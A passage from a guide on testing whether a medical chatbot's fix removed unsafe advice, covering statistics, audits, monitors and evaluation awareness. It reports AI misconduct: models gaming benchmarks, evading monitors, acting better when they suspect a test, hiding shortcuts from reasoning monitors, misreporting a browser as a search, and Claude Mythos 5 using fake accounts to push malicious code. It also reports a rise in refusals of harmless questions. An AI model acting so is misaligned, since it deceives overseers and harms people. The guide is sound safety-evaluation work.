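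| Agrees with the patient's mistake | 8.0 → 6.2 (−1.8) | 2.4 → 2.0 (−0.4) | 7.2 → 6.6 (−0.6) | 15.0 → 14.0 (−1.0) |
| Refuses a harmless question | 2.0 → 4.4 (+2.4) | 1.6 → 2.2 (+0.6) | 2.8 → 3.8 (+1.0) | 1.8 → 2.8 (+1.0) |

The top row shows residual behaviour in the nurses' form, where the chatbot still recommends a double dose 9.8% of the time after the fix. That rate is the measure of residual behaviour, however much it has changed. The drop of 1.8 points is small enough to be chance, so the fix may have had no effect in this form.

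To check whether the behaviour has moved, the developer should compare the rates before and after the fix. When a patient has been arguing for several turns, the fixed chatbot tells the patient to stop the medicine 8.2% of the time, up from 1.2% before the fix. The 14% rate in the fourth row is higher, but it was 15% before, so this is an old fault that the fix didn't correct.

### Correcting for many cells

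The sixteen cells below the top row are a search for unexpected harm, and a search that wide turns up false alarms. If the fix had changed none of these rates, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still have about a 56% chance of flagging at least one cell:

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Ong and colleagues applied to their grid of 67 behaviours, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. The developer calculates a *p*-value for each cell, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed, and sorts the *m* values from smallest to largest. The developer then finds the largest rank *k* for which

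$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags that cell and all those before it. With *q* = 5% and *m* = 16, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.0031, or the two smallest below 0.0063, and so on. The jump in advice to stop a medicine has a *p*-value below one in a million and passes easily. The rise in refusals in plain chat, from 2.0% to 4.4%, has a *p*-value of about 0.03. It would have counted as significant on its own but fails here.

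A result that isn't statistically significant after correction may still reflect real harm. Refusals rose in all four contexts, which is a reason to measure them again on new questions. About 840 questions per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in refusals from 2.0% to 4.4%.

The correction also makes small harms harder to detect. With 500 questions per cell, the developer would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, but only about a 5% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. For severe harms, it is better to require evidence that any rise is tolerably small. The developer decides beforehand how large a rise would be tolerable, say one percentage point, and requires the whole 95% interval for the change to lie below it. Advice to stop a medicine rose by only 0.2 points in plain chat, but the interval runs from −1.1 to +1.5, so this cell fails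 too. With the same rates, passing would take about 1,300 questions per model.

### A detector from outside the fix

A judge that selected the training examples or supplied the reward is poorly suited to testing whether the behaviour is gone, as is a monitor used in training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same doubt about AI companies' published results, because it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game the alignment benchmarks. The test should therefore include at least one detector that played no part in designing the fix.

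Two detectors also allow an estimate of what both missed. Suppose a new judge and a pharmacist check the same 2,000 answers. The judge finds 20 that really are dangerous, the pharmacist finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the two work independently, the judge has caught 10 of the pharmacist's 15, or two thirds, so its 20 should be about two thirds of the total:

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

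Together the two detectors found 25 different cases, which leaves about five that neither caught. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If some answers are hard for both detectors to recognise, the true number of missed cases is higher.

### Audits over several turns

The displacement in the grid appeared only in the fifth turn, and fixed questions are poorly suited to finding such faults because they can't be adapted to the chatbot's replies. Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool that Chen and colleagues used for their audits, automates the conversation. A person writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether the chatbot will recommend a double dose to a patient who says a doctor approved it". An auditor model then invents the setting, plays the patient and makes up the results of any tools the chatbot calls. If one approach fails, the auditor can rewind the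 conversation and try another. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on a list of behaviours.

The audits of both chatbots should use the same instructions, auditor and turn limit. The auditor adapts to each chatbot, so the conversations will differ, and only the scores over many instructions are comparable. Audits can also show that a benchmark overstated a method's success, as they did for the best method against deception in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

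Test settings for agents take more work to build. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built on Petri to simulate a research assistant inside a leading AI company, and tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the strength of this evidence depends on whether the models took the simulation for real work.

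### Traces inside the model

A developer who has the weights can look for a tendency that no longer shows in the chatbot's answers. One way is to give the fixed chatbot several wrong answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. If it still assigns "take two tablets" a much higher probability than other mistakes of the same kind, training has probably only suppressed the old answer. Shone and Dunlap found hidden knowledge in much this way in their unlearning study.

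Another check is to steer the chatbot gently towards the bad advice, or to fine-tune a copy on a few dangerous answers. Both methods need a reference model that never had the fault, because almost any model will misbehave if pushed hard enough. Suppose fine-tuning on 20 bad examples brings the rate of dangerous answers to 10% in the fixed chatbot and 1% in the reference model. Some of the old behaviour has then survived, even if no ordinary question reveals it.

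Probes are harder to interpret here. A chatbot that has learned to avoid double doses may well represent the idea of a double dose while writing a correct answer, so a probe that still detects that idea does not prove there is a hidden fault.

### After release, and after more training

No test set contains everything that patients will ask. After release, the clinic should therefore have people check a random sample of real conversations every month, as well as those the monitor flags. The sample should include extra cases from rare contexts such as the nurses' form. METR (2026) gave weight to evidence from real use when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

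Searches of real records can miss cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases where Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage picked out. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

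Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of catching four out of four. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the scan, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

The developer should repeat the whole procedure after any further training, even on harmless data. Each repeat needs new reserved questions. The developer should compare the new model with both the previous version and the original, because increases in harmful behaviour that are each too small to notice can add up.

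### Extra tests for steering and monitors

With steering, the developer can test the same weights with the vector on and off. The old rate of 12% should return when the vector is off. If it doesn't, something else has changed. The developer should fill in the grid at several strengths, some below and some above the planned one, because a side effect that grows steadily with strength is much better evidence than a single unusual result. Random vectors of the same size serve as a control. The grid should also include the jailbreak tests.

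A monitor doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the test has to measure what the monitor catches. Testers usually plant known harmful cases in the normal stream without warning the reviewers, then count how many raise an alarm and get the right response. If the monitor catches all 29 planted cases, its detection rate on such cases is probably at least 90%. If it catches 93 of 100, the rate is probably between 86% and 97%.

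These figures hold only for harm that resembles the planted cases. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports AISI's finding that one monitor missed 0.2% of sabotage attempts in a basic test and 23% after the researchers optimised the attacks. Someone who knows how the monitor works and wants to beat it should write some of the planted cases.

Harm can also move to places the monitor doesn't cover. If the clinic's monitor checks replies to patients, the developer should also sample the chatbot's reminders, its notes in medical records and its messages to other software. Checking these other outputs is more urgent with agents. In a misconfigured AISI test with an impossible task, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's infrastructure, and set off a security alert. A monitor that covered only the model's work inside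 the test environment could have missed this.

If a monitor reads a model's written reasoning, the developer should count harmful actions separately from what the reasoning mentions. A penalty that Google applied by accident made models mention their shortcuts less often, but there was no sign that they took fewer shortcuts.

### Models that recognise the test

All of these tests rely on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it, undermines that assumption and is the main limit on what this evidence can prove. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

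Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the test cases. It misbehaves at rate *r*ₜ in those and at rate *r*ᵤ when it suspects nothing. The test measures

$$m = a\,r_t + (1-a)\,r_u$$

but if the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the developer needs to know *r*ᵤ. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, and only the remaining cases are informative. With *a* = 96%, a clean result on 800 questions shrinks to a clean result on 32, and the upper bound on *r*ᵤ goes from 0.4% to about 9%.

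That is a pessimistic reading, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and believing it need not change what the model does. If the model also suspects that it is being tested in ordinary use, it may behave just as carefully there.

Anthropic's own measure for the same model is narrower. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that reports these figures, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate,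 readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

In an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they were aware of the test. Better scores alone can't settle this, because either could produce them.

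### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to build the test from real work, so that it looks like ordinary use. The clinic could take 2,000 real conversations, remove the patients' names, cut each one off just before the chatbot's answer, and have the fixed model write a new answer. No patient receives these answers, so a dangerous one does no harm.

OpenAI described this method in December 2025, in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*. Its models showed much less suspicion of being tested with it than in conventional tests. OpenAI also used the method to find a new fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

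Real conversations contain few attacks and few disasters, so replaying them is better for testing common faults than rare ones. The earlier turns come from an older model, and the new one may notice the difference in style. An agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat because files and websites will have changed, and the model may recognise simulated replacements as a test. Patients also may not want the clinic to reuse their conversations, even with names removed.

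Developers can measure how realistic a test is. Souly and colleagues checked whether models raised the possibility of a test unprompted, and whether they could tell tests from real use when asked. In some cases a model seldom mentioned testing but could still tell the difference, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

### Steering the suspicion away

The developer can also steer the model during the test, using a vector that reduces the activations associated with being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, checked whether this works on a model with a known difference in behaviour. They had trained it to add type hints, which label the kinds of data in a Python program, when it recognised a test but not in ordinary use. Steering made it write code as it did in ordinary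 use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They took the vector from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on knowing the behaviour in advance.

Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour became moderately more common in some tests. This suggests that the awareness had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

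Both outcomes of such a test are ambiguous. If harmful behaviour rises, the vector may have removed the suspicion that was holding it back, or it may have weakened refusals as a side effect, as steering often does. Comparing the results with those from random vectors of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations, as does testing a second model that people have good reason to trust. If nothing changes, the model may be safe, or the vector may have removed the suspicion from the written reasoning but left it elsewhere in the activations. Type hints are also an artificial habit with a clear cue, whereas a model that became suspicious through ordinary training may represent its suspicion less neatly.

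Testing will probably become harder as models become more capable. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test. This strengthens the case for giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals, because they will learn less from what it says.

### An outside judgement

Anthropic's published arguments about its models' risks rest partly on tests like these. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and supports this with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the actual training and the alignment assessment. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims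 only that the expected harm is low. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Evaluation awareness could weaken several of this case's four arguments at once, because the evidence on earlier models also came partly from tests those models might have recognised. Together, the arguments therefore offer less protection than they would if they were independent.

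In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the report's internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

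The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed passages, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had made a related criticism in March, when its main disagreement with the report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that turned up elsewhere.

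If a model is judged safe because its capabilities are limited, each stronger model needs a new assessment. This matters little for a chatbot that answers questions about tablets, but a developer of powerful agents should say which evidence reflects harmful things the model can't do and which reflects things it could do but doesn't.

### What a passed test lets a developer claim

The chatbot in the grid should not go into service. Suppose the developer adds training examples in the nurses' form and from long conversations, repeats the procedure with new questions, and this time version 3 passes. A fair public statement, again with invented results, could read:

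> Version 3 did not recommend a double dose in any of 3,000 answers to new questions about missed doses, 750 in each of four contexts: plain chat, the nurses' form, messages with a photograph, and the fifth turn of a conversation. Version 1 did so 376 times on the same questions. Our judge catches about 90% of such answers. Allowing for this, the 95% upper bound on version 3's rate is 0.44% in each context taken alone. The bound assumes that patients ask similar questions and that the chatbot behaves the same way when it does not detect that it is being tested. We have not been able to confirm the second assumption. In 16 other combinations of behaviour and context, we found no statistically significant increase in harm after correcting for multiple tests, but we would probably have missed an increase of less than about four percentage points. A few bad examples still make version 3 recommend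 double doses more quickly than a comparable model that never did so. We therefore claim only that version 3 does not give this advice under the conditions we tested, not that training has removed the tendency. We tested only in English, and the results apply only to version 3 with its current instructions and no further training.
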